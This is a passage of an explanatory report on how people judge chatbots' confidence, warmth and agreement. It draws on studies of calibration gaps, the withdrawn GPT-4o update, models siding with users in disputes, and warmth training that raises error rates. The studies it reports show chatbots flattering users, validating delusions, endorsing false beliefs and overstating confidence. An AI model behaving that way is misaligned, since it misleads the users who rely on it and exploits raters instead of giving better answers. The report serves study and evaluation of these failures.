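A language model writes by assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to the letter it picks is a measure of its internal confidence. Whether a model gives B a probability of 95% or 55%, it will probably choose B and write an explanation for it, and the reader sees only the explanation.

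The cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared these internal probabilities with what people inferred from the text, and found that people generally overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers (UC Irvine, 2025). *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same result, saying that users had more confidence in the answers than the models' token probabilities implied.

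Steyvers and colleagues distinguish two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between users' confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence in them. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well users' confidence and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

An invented example shows why the gaps need different remedies. A chatbot answers 200 questions. Its internal confidence is 95% for 100 of the answers, and 95 of those are right. Its internal confidence is 55% for the other 100, and 55 of those are right. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% means no discrimination between right and wrong answers.

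| Whose confidence | In the 95% answers | In the 55% answers | Average | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, internally | 95% | 55% | 75% | 77% |
| Readers of equally assured text | 85% | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| The same readers, told that the chatbot is right 75% of the time | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Readers of text worded to match the model's confidence | 90% | 60% | 75% | 77% |

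A general warning about accuracy removes readers' overconfidence but doesn't help them spot wrong answers. The notice on many chatbots that they can make mistakes has this weakness because it applies equally to every answer. Only wording that varies from answer to answer can narrow the discrimination gap.

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Length is another sign of knowledge that is more reliable in people than in chatbots, because a person needs to know something about a subject to write a page about it.

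Steyvers and colleagues then changed the wording of the explanations to express more or less certainty, depending on the model's internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. The new wording is only as reliable as the internal probabilities it is based on. If a model has learned a common misconception and gives it a probability of 95%, the explanation will sound very certain. A developer also has to make the change, because, as Cash and colleagues point out, a typical user is unlikely to know how to find or interpret these probabilities.

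### Asking a chatbot how sure it is

A user could instead ask the chatbot how confident it is. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares stated confidence with token probabilities on 2,487 questions like those in American medical examinations. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 out of 100 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. All the models consistently stated more than 80, whether or not the answer was right. Their token probabilities were also high, but in every model they were significantly more likely to exceed 80% for right answers than for wrong ones. When a model was wrong, it had often spread its probability over several options.

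A chatbot's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Performance of the Large Language Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 166 of 237 questions correctly (70.0%) on a Chinese nursing examination. It gave 232 of its answers a confidence score of 8 or higher, and 165 of those were correct (71.1%). Learning that GPT-4o was highly confident should therefore have raised a user's confidence in an answer by about one percentage point.

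Low confidence scores were more informative, but rare. The four chatbots in the study gave 948 answers, of which 224 (24%) were wrong. They rated their confidence below 8 for only 28 answers, and 18 of those (64%) were wrong, so users would have had good reason to heed a low score. But those 18 were only 8% of all the errors, so a high score gave users very little reason to be reassured.

In one study by Cash and colleagues, 502 people and two chatbots predicted American football results. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was well calibrated on average, with an expected accuracy of 67.1% and an actual accuracy of 66.4%. But its confidence in individual predictions hardly separated right from wrong. On the measure in the last column of the invented example, it scored 55% and people scored 52%. Both scores may be low because football games are hard to predict.

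A drawing game produced a larger difference. After five practice sketches with feedback, participants guessed what 20 rough sketches showed, with 15 seconds for each. They estimated their total score before and after this main round, which had no feedback. Each chatbot played the same game 30 times.

| | Right, out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
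| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

ChatGPT was as good as people at identifying sketches in the game, and before playing, it estimated its score more accurately than they estimated theirs. Playing made people's estimates more accurate but made the chatbots' less accurate. People's average error fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. Gemini, a Google chatbot, identified almost none of the sketches but afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.

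Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how a task feels. Someone who struggles to make out a drawing knows that the guess may be bad, but a chatbot has no such experience. Both chatbots were still more confident in their right guesses than in their wrong ones, about as reliably as people were, though Cash and colleagues advise scepticism about Gemini's result because it had so few right guesses. A chatbot can therefore have some ability to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right, yet badly misjudge how many are right.

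These measurements come from models released between 2022 and early 2025, and newer models may express uncertainty better. But according to Carnegie Mellon's account, overconfidence was detectable across different models over time, so newer versions may still be overconfident.

### The cost of admitting doubt

Suppose two chatbots are each right on 86% of questions. One expresses doubt about a fifth of its answers, and is right on half of those and on 95% of the rest. The other always sounds sure. A user who cannot check the answers may well take the second chatbot's confidence as a sign that it knows more.

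The candid chatbot benefits when users check answers. The answers it gives with certainty are wrong 5% of the time, compared with 14% for its rival. After ten checked answers, there is a 78% chance that the rival has been sure and wrong at least once, compared with 34% for the candid chatbot. A user who checks one answer in ten would need to ask a hundred questions to check that many. If the user never checks, the candid chatbot may never recover the trust it lost by admitting doubt.

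In a small experiment at Aalborg University with 24 participants, people had more trust in a chatbot, especially in its competence, when it answered confidently. They also chose it more often as their main source of information. But some became sceptical when it seemed too sure, particularly if it could not support its claims. One participant said that it "felt honest" when the chatbot admitted it was not sure.

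In Mayer and colleagues' model, these participants seem to have taken doubt as a sign of less ability but more integrity. If so, hedging could lower trust in a chatbot on factual questions, where ability matters most, and raise it when users worry about being misled. This is only a plausible interpretation, since it rests on a few remarks from a study of 24 people.

The evidence that expressing doubt earns trust later comes mainly from human advisers, such as the witnesses whose admitted uncertainty protected their credibility when an error came to light. Steyvers and colleagues instead show that matched wording helps readers judge which answers to believe, which means believing doubtful answers less. A developer who measured only average trust could mistake this improvement for a failure.

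How a chatbot expresses doubt may also matter. If Gaertig and Simmons's findings about human advisers hold for chatbots, "there is about a 60% chance that this is right" would reduce trust less than "I'm not sure". But a percentage sounds like a measurement, and GPT-4o's scores on the nursing questions would have misled anyone who treated them as measurements. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues note that few researchers have examined how confidence scores, both well calibrated and miscalibrated, affect the decisions of people who see them.

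### When the signs are fair evidence

Confidence can be a sign of accuracy, even among people who overestimate how much they know. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) asked 503 people to judge whether news headlines were accurate. Participants were more likely to be right when they were confident in a particular judgement, but those with more general confidence in their own ability tended to make more mistakes.

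The assured tone of many chatbots is closer to the general kind, and training helps explain why. Learning to predict text teaches a model to write fluently about every subject, including those where it has learned few facts. Developers then often adjust the model using people's ratings. If the raters prefer answers that sound sure and cannot tell which ones are wrong, this training rewards the model for sounding sure all the time, whatever its internal probabilities are.

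A different reward would favour honest confidence. Suppose a model's answer has a chance *p* of being right, and the model states a confidence *s*. Developers could penalise it by the square of the distance between *s* and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The expected penalty is then

*p*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*²

which is smallest when *s* equals *p*. With a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 60% expects to lose 0.24, and one that states 100% expects to lose 0.40. Bluffing no longer pays, and stated confidence becomes fair evidence, at least on questions like those used in training.

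This method needs questions with known correct answers, so it could teach a chatbot to express the right amount of doubt about a drug dose, but not about whether a user should take a job in another city.

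## Chatbots that are warm or agree with the user

People want an adviser who knows the answer and is on their side. Mayer and colleagues count benevolence as a basis for trust, so it is reasonable for people to look for signs of it, the obvious ones being friendliness and agreement. But developers can train a chatbot to produce both, sometimes without intending to.

### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong with the update, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the updated chatbot praised almost any idea uncritically, and users reported that it supported delusions. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025)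 that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement when tested alone. One was a new reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

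Before the release, the model's scores on OpenAI's tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Users liked the model in a trial but complained about it within days. One possible explanation is that people enjoy praise until they find out that everyone else is getting it too. Someone in a small trial sees only the praise for their own idea, but after a public release, people can compare conversations and see the chatbot praising obviously bad plans.

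In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. This should help with flattery that people grow tired of. It would do less about bad advice that they never recognise as bad. A client who overpays a fund manager, for example, can stay satisfied for years.

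### How ratings teach a chatbot to agree

Developers commonly use people's preferences in training as follows.

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same message, and a rater picks the better one.
2. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They adjust it until the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible, using the logistic function of the difference in scores:

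   chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The chatbot then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose users state a mistaken belief, the chatbot can either correct them or agree, and raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. This could happen even if no rater wants to be misled, as long as 45% of them spot the mistake and the other 55% share it. A reward model trained on these choices would then score the agreeing answer ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher than the correction.

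If raters preferred the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a chatbot that always gave the higher-scoring answer would agree every time. Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the chatbot for departing from how it wrote before. With the usual form of penalty, training that runs to completion multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(lead/*β*), where lead is the agreeing answer's advantage in score and *β* is the strength of the penalty. A chatbot that originally agreed with 20% of mistaken users would agree with 65% of them if *β* were 0.1, and with 93% if *β* were 0.05.

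A second reward signal can hold agreement back. Suppose that another signal, based on correctness, puts the correcting answer 0.3 points ahead, and the developers give user ratings a share *w* of the total weight. The correcting answer's overall lead is then

0.3(1 − *w*) − 0.2*w* = 0.3 − 0.5*w*

This is still positive at a share of 50% but negative at 70%. The direction of training reverses at 60%, even though neither the users nor their ratings have changed. OpenAI has not published its weights, but such a reversal would fit its account of several harmless-looking changes that together changed the outcome.

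Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of giving better answers. The financial advisers who reinforced mystery clients' mistakes did so when it earned them money, but a chatbot can learn to reinforce users' mistakes without any motive if its ratings slightly favor agreement.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures a kind of sycophancy in which a chatbot approves of whatever a user has done. This is hard to detect with an answer key, unlike agreement with a false statement. A chatbot can even show this approval by disagreeing with the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" rejects the claim but flatters the user.

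Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one case where someone left their rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top-voted human reply said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

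Approval this easy to get is weak evidence that a user is in the right. Suppose that half the people who describe a dispute to a chatbot are in the right. Even if the chatbot sided with all of them, its approval would raise a user's chance of being in the right only from 50% to 66%, because it would also side with 51% of the people in the wrong. Criticism from the same chatbot would be much stronger evidence, because it would criticise only people who were in the wrong.

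Reddit voters can be wrong, and their norms may be peculiar to the forum, but Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used other people's judgements as the baseline. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher on average, which seems to mean percentage points, because the results chart labels each model with its difference from 39%.

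Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such approval. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight turns with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had set up to be sycophantic or not. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the reply took the participant's side.

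| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those whose adviser had disapproved, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose adviser had approved. This may be partly because the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

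Participants trusted the chatbot more when it took their side. Their trust in its ability was 6 to 8% higher, and their trust in its integrity was 6 to 9% higher. They also rated its replies as better and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the laboratory, people without feedback also gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them. Judging advisers by agreement can be a sound strategy for someone who is right more often than not, but people in a quarrel are clearly biased towards their own side.

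These gains in trust are small compared with the effects on what participants believed about themselves. Some of the difference in trust may come from people giving lower ratings to an adviser who had just told them they were wrong. The experiments had no neutral adviser, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so a few of the approving replies may have been good advice. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people trust a worse adviser more, since other people had already judged those cases.

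In the second experiment, stated trust again did not match reliance. Participants trusted a reply more, especially its integrity, if they believed a person had written it. But labelling the reply as human or AI made no significant difference to how far it changed their minds, so being wary of AI did not protect them from an AI that agreed with them.

In the first experiment, a friendly, human-like tone had no significant effect on participants' view of the dispute. Participants trusted the adviser's integrity more when it agreed with them, but the friendly tone reduced this difference. Either the tone made disagreement seem better intentioned, or it made agreement seem less sincere.

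### Training models to be warm

Cheng and colleagues varied tone and agreement separately in that experiment, but training a model to be friendlier may change both at once. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama.

The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to make the chatbot's replies warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They trained each model on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers. The warm versions made more mistakes on every kind of question.

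| Questions | Rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| All four kinds, nothing added | 7.4 |
| With a remark that the user feels sad | 11.9 |
| With a wrong belief stated by the user | 11.0 |
| With a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract puts the rise at 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages are below that range or near the bottom of it, so the upper end must describe particular models and conditions. Public accounts then changed percentage points to percentages. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) call the warm chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", and the Cypriot newspaper Politis reports 10% to 30% more errors. These are different quantities. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, the increase is 10 percentage points, but the model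 makes 50% more errors and gives 12.5% fewer right answers.

In one test question, the user expressed the belief that Adolf Hitler had escaped to Argentina in 1945. According to Politis, the original model flatly rejected the idea. The warm one replied that many people believed it and that, although there was no definitive proof, supporters of the theory pointed to declassified documents. Each part of that reply might be accurate, but a reader would still think the question was open.

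To check whether any retraining would have raised error rates as much, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The retrained models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in error rate only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

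The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who looked only at those tests would have found no problem with the other four models. OpenAI's scores before the GPT-4o release had also looked good.

Agreement with the user can't be the whole explanation, because errors also rose on trivia questions that included no user opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues say the cause is still uncertain. Models may have learned from human writing that warm language and evasion go together, since people often soften hard truths to keep a relationship pleasant. Another possibility is that raters had already rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training, for which Ibrahim and colleagues cite *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, a 2024 paper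 by Sharma and colleagues. Either way, training for warmth would strengthen a tendency the model already had.

The study measured the chatbots' answers, not people's trust in them. It shows that making a chatbot seem kinder can make it less accurate, at least with this method and these models. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that companies with more elaborate training may avoid some of this loss of accuracy, but they expect many developers of companion and counselling apps to use simple methods like the study's.

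### Warmth and checking

Liao and Sundar's participants found false health claims more credible when they came from the more conversational assistant. But no participants received accurate information, so the result does not show whether a conversational style makes people worse at spotting errors or more likely to believe everything the assistant says. If people become more likely to believe everything, the same style would also lead them to believe an accurate assistant more.

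*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) varied correctness as well as tone. The researchers gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot showed its answer to each question and got three of the six wrong. Half the participants saw the answers in a neutral tone, while the rest saw the same answers with emojis and emotional words, starting with "Amazing question!" and ending with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or consult another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

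Participants were more likely to choose the chatbot's wrong answers if it was warm, and Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But their estimates suggest that warmth increases agreement whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Warmth multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.1 when the chatbot was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Only the first effect was statistically significant (*p* = 0.030, compared with 0.057), but the two are so close in size that the experiment gives no reason to think warmth has a different effect when the chatbot is wrong. The effect across all answers was not significant.

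Warmth also did not significantly reduce the number of right answers participants gave when the chatbot was wrong. These results are compatible because someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to choose among three others, two of which are wrong.

Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking depended mostly on habit. For every one of the six questions, 82 participants opened at least one page that was not an AI tool, while 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Their trust made them more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

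The experiment may understate the effect of warmth because the neutral chatbot did not seem cold: participants rated its warmth at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one. The experiment may also overstate the effect, since the chatbot was wrong half the time on questions chosen to be hard for AI, and participants had little chance to find out which answers were wrong. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment on financial advice in which people trusted an extroverted AI adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse.

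McVerry reports that some of Liao and Sundar's participants saw only a small warning icon, which did not lower their trust, while others had to press the checking button before going on. Habit matters less when checking is compulsory, but few people would tolerate having to check every sentence a chatbot writes.

### Caring about someone and seeming to

Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer positive intent. A chatbot can therefore be warm whether or not it helps the user. Warmth in this sense differs from benevolence, which is actual good will.

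People who care about someone and people who only want to be liked behave differently when the pleasing reply is not the helpful one. A friend who says "you owe her an apology" risks an argument, and possibly the friendship. Someone who only wanted to be liked would have kept quiet, so the remark is good evidence that the friend cares. Kind words from a chatbot are poor evidence of this, because a developer can easily add them to every reply. Automatic criticism is no better, and a user can't learn who was at fault in a quarrel from a chatbot that approves of everybody or criticises everybody.

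Someone who doubts that a chatbot can care about anyone can still ask whether its developer cares about users, as Manzini and colleagues do. The best evidence would be a decision that served users but hurt the company in some way. OpenAI withdrew an update that its trial users had liked, and promised to block future releases over similar problems even when trials with users look good. This counts in its favour, but it would be stronger evidence if the company had acted before the public complaints, which also gave it a commercial reason to withdraw the update.

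Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will solve the problem on their own, because users prefer the sycophantic chatbot and return to it. They suggest that regulators could require audits for sycophancy before a model is released. Companies also have some commercial reason to avoid sycophancy, since the GPT-4o update embarrassed OpenAI. But that update was flattering enough for people to notice, and they might never notice a chatbot that takes the user's side a little too often in private quarrels.

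### What warmth is good for

Warmth has benefits that accuracy tests don't measure. Someone who has just been bereaved may want only comfort. People who want advice may say more to an adviser who seems kind. For example, a patient might admit to having stopped taking a medicine, and the adviser could then suggest something more useful. People may also be more willing to act on a warm adviser's suggestions, just as patients who trust their doctors are somewhat more likely to follow treatment.

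Whether this makes up for the extra errors depends on the numbers, as with the two invented doctors. Suppose a neutral chatbot matches the first doctor, who was right 90% of the time and whose patients followed 60% of the advice, for a net benefit of 48. Suppose warmth raises the share people follow to 75%, roughly what Yazan and colleagues' estimates would imply, and lowers accuracy by the 7.4 points that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Of every 100 pieces of advice, people then follow about 62 right ones and 13 wrong ones, for a net benefit of 49, which is very slightly better. But if wrong advice does three times as much harm as right advice does good, the neutral chatbot is clearly better, at 36 compared with 23.

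So trading some accuracy for warmth might be worthwhile for advice about houseplants but not for advice about drug doses. Another problem with the case for disclosure is that a warm chatbot encourages people to say how they feel, and the warm models lost the most accuracy when users said they were sad. The people who most need a kind adviser would therefore get its least accurate answers.

### Warmth without the errors

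That trade-off may be avoidable, because a warm reply can still be accurate. The warm chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment rewrote the neutral chatbot's answers, so the facts stayed the same. Cheng and colleagues wrote friendly replies that told participants they were in the wrong, and found no sign that these worked less well than neutral replies with the same message.

Accuracy can drop when a model has to produce the facts and a warm tone together. Ibrahim and colleagues' rewritten replies were meant to be as accurate as the originals, but models trained on them answered new questions less accurately. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, usually reduced accuracy less, but it still lowered one model's accuracy by up to 14 points when users had stated a wrong belief.

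One remedy could be to have a model produce its answer first and adjust the tone afterwards, as Yazan and colleagues did. The rewriting would have to preserve any disagreement with the user, since a warm style is most likely to soften that part. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but they consider it an open question whether either would work.

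The users' messages in the training conversations may matter as much as the replies. If most of the users are pleasant, the training data will contain few examples of being kind to someone while refusing to go along with them. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. They wanted to fix another side effect of warmth training, that models become easier to talk into giving harmful help. Ibrahim and colleagues had not found that side effect in their models, so it may depend on the training data or the test. Cheung and Yang's method is meant to improve safety, not factual accuracy, but a model trained to stay kind to hostile users without giving in to them might also be better at correcting sad users.

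## AI as a partner in thinking

Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol wants an answer. Someone deciding whether to take a job abroad may not yet know what to ask. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, want AI systems that can help with the second kind of problem, and call them partners in thought rather than tools for thought. They set three conditions for such a partnership:

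1. The system understands the user, including the user's goals, limits and mistaken beliefs.
2. The user understands the system well enough to follow what it is doing and why.
3. Both share a picture of the world that is adequate for the problem.

A system that only answers questions can do well with just accurate knowledge of the world, since the answer to a question such as the boiling point of ethanol does not depend on who asks. Collins and colleagues still include accuracy among their conditions for a thought partner. Their paper sets out a research programme and does not test whether systems that meet the conditions give better help.

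### A job abroad

Imagine a woman with a month to decide whether to accept a better-paid job abroad. Her husband works and her father is ill. A good thought partner might contribute any of the following.

| Contribution | Can anyone mark it right or wrong? |
|---|---|
| The income tax on the new salary | Yes, against the tax rules |
| Typical rents near the office | Yes, approximately, against current listings |
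| "Would your husband be allowed to work there?" | No, although the answer to the question can be right or wrong |
| "The raise may not make up for losing his salary" | The sums, yes, but not how much the money should matter |
| "You said you wanted to be near your father this year" | Whether she said it, yes, but not whether it should decide the matter |

The question about her husband contains no factual claim, so it wouldn't raise a score for factual correctness. It could still be the most useful item in the table. Suppose she would value the move, compared with staying, at +10 if he can work there and −20 if he can't. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance he can't. If nobody asks and she accepts, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. If she finds out first and goes only if he can work, it is 0.7 × 10, or 7, so the question is worth 6 points to her. Correcting the rent by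 2% would improve the adviser's score but wouldn't help her if she would make the same choice either way.

The question is valuable because it leads her to a truth, as a defender of correctness can point out. But an adviser could tell her fifty true things about tax, never mention her husband, and still be right every time. This adviser wouldn't know which truths matter to her, because that depends on the +10 and the −20, which only she can supply.

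She also needs to understand the system. Otherwise she can't tell whether an objection responds to her situation or comes up in every conversation about moving, or whether the system, like the assistant that booked holidays, has a commercial reason to favour one choice.

To understand her, the system also needs her to be frank. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang in which participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI ones. But people were less willing to tell a financial adviser about their situation if it was caused by frivolous spending rather than a medical emergency, and embarrassment made AI more attractive. If the woman is considering the job because of gambling debts, she may be more willing to tell an AI about them, even if she thinks a human adviser is more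 competent.

Some understanding also takes time. In *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out that some of the most meaningful collaborations develop over months or lifetimes. Only an adviser with some memory of earlier conversations could remind her what she had said about her father.

### What users say they value

In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) surveyed 173 people in the United States about ChatGPT and Google before their experiment on warm chatbots. All of them used Google daily, and 113 also used ChatGPT daily, while the other 60 used it less often. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. Three of the statements said that they would prefer ChatGPT for a particular reason "even if it sometimes provides incorrect or misleading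 information".

| Statement | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer ChatGPT because it is easier, despite errors | 3.54 | 2.38 |
| Prefer it because it feels human-like, despite errors | 3.52 | 2.72 |
| Prefer it because it is conversational, despite errors | 3.48 | 2.68 |
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| Google is trustworthy | 4.17 | 4.00 |

Yazan and colleagues conclude that users may be willing to trade factual accuracy for a more personal interaction. The answers give this conclusion only limited support, because the statements didn't specify how much accuracy users would give up. Web pages are sometimes wrong too, and people who used both ChatGPT and Google daily trusted ChatGPT slightly more, so they could agree with all three statements without thinking they were losing any accuracy. A better question would offer a choice between a pleasant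 assistant that is right 85% of the time and a dull one that is right 95% of the time. Yazan and colleagues also suggest that people who use both may check ChatGPT's answers with Google, in which case its errors would do them less harm.

In both groups, the most common reason for preferring ChatGPT was that its responses were more personalised. This fits the first condition for a thought partner, although people can feel that a system understands them when it doesn't.

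People who get their news from chatbots give similar reasons. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes two interview studies, one with 20 participants and one with 53. All 20 people in the first study preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher. They knew the answers were imperfect but considered them convenient and less biased. They used chatbots to get a basic understanding of a topic and still turned to established outlets for high-stakes stories, which is sensible because a chatbot's errors do more harm in some cases than in others. Participants in the second study liked being able to tailor the information to their interests.

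Their way of judging the answers was less sensible. Many scanned the citations for names such as CNN, often without clicking the links, and reasoned that they could trust the chatbot because they trusted its source. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center tested chatbots and found misattributed quotations and invented links.

A survey of 115 University of Edinburgh students gives more support to the defender of correctness. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) found that perceived expertise and ethical risk were the strongest predictors of trust in ChatGPT, while human-likeness was not a significant one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the American survey, because someone can enjoy talking to a chatbot without trusting it more. But perceived expertise isn't the same as accuracy. Citing sources was one of the tasks for which the students trusted ChatGPT least,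 but those with more confidence in its citations tended to trust it more overall. Two-thirds of the students studied computer science, so they may not resemble other users.

None of these studies recorded what people did when accuracy and convenience conflicted. People who tell an interviewer that they check important stories may not do so when they are busy. In the later experiment on warm chatbots, many participants never consulted sources other than AI tools.

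### Chatbots that challenge people

A thought partner that never objects would be little help with a bad plan, but objecting may reduce the user's trust. In the experiments on quarrels, participants trusted a chatbot less when it told them they were in the wrong.

Olga Mack reports the opposite from a law course she taught at UC Law San Francisco in autumn 2025. Her students used an AI coach called Frankie to work through realistic cases about advising product teams (*What We Learned When Law Students Worked Alongside an AI Coach*, 2026). In Above the Law's *Why Helpful Legal AI Is Often the Least Trustworthy* (2026), she writes that trust rose when Frankie questioned students' assumptions or raised competing considerations. It fell when Frankie repeated itself or produced generic checklists, and repetition damaged trust more than hard questions did. Students also ended their sessions sooner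 when Frankie recycled prompts.

In a second article, *Why Legal AI Needs Mentors Not Models* (Above the Law, 2026), Mack writes that when Frankie presented its conclusions as definitive, students moved faster but learned less, and deferred to it instead of reasoning.

The articles give neither the number of students nor any figures for trust. Mack does not describe randomly assigning students to a coach that challenged them or one that didn't, so the challenging exchanges may have involved more interesting problems. She also has an interest in the result. Her Stanford Law School profile, *Olga V. Mack*, lists the coach among the AI products she works on, and Product Law Hub's *Become a Certified Product Lawyer* promoted the pilot by offering testers a credential. Her students may have been reluctant to criticise their teacher's product. The pilot is weak evidence that students trust a coach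 more when it challenges them, but the idea is worth testing in an experiment. If the finding holds up, one explanation would be that students expect to have their arguments challenged in a course, whereas people describing a quarrel hope for support.

Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, provide much stronger evidence about what challenge does to beliefs. Participants rated their agreement with ten common financial misconceptions, such as the idea that past performance reliably predicts the market, on a scale from −100 to 100. They explained why they found their highest-rated statement convincing, and later rated it again. In the second of three studies, what happened in between depended on the group:

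- A chatbot based on GPT-4o tried to correct the misconception.
- A chatbot discussed the misconception without instructions to correct it.
- Participants wrote out their own reasons for the belief.
- Participants in a control group defined some financial terms.

The correcting chatbot lowered belief by about 49 points compared with the control group. The chatbot that only discussed the belief made no significant difference on average, but 27.6% of the people who used it moved at least 5 points further towards the misconception, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Writing out reasons alone also strengthened more people's beliefs than in the control group, but by a smaller margin.

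Ross and colleagues offer an explanation. They asked GPT-4o five times how far it agreed with each misconception, and its answers to some of them ranged from agreement to disagreement. So when a participant wanted to talk over a belief, the chatbot could have endorsed it. A chatbot that discusses a plan without objecting may also make the plan seem reasonable.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Only the correcting chatbot held a conversation of several turns, so some of its effect may come from the amount of discussion rather than the intention to correct. Ross and colleagues also excluded 24% of the people assigned to that chatbot, many more than in the other groups, partly for sending fewer than three relevant messages. The excluded people may have been the least persuaded, but even if they had changed no more than the control group, the average effect would still be about 37 points.

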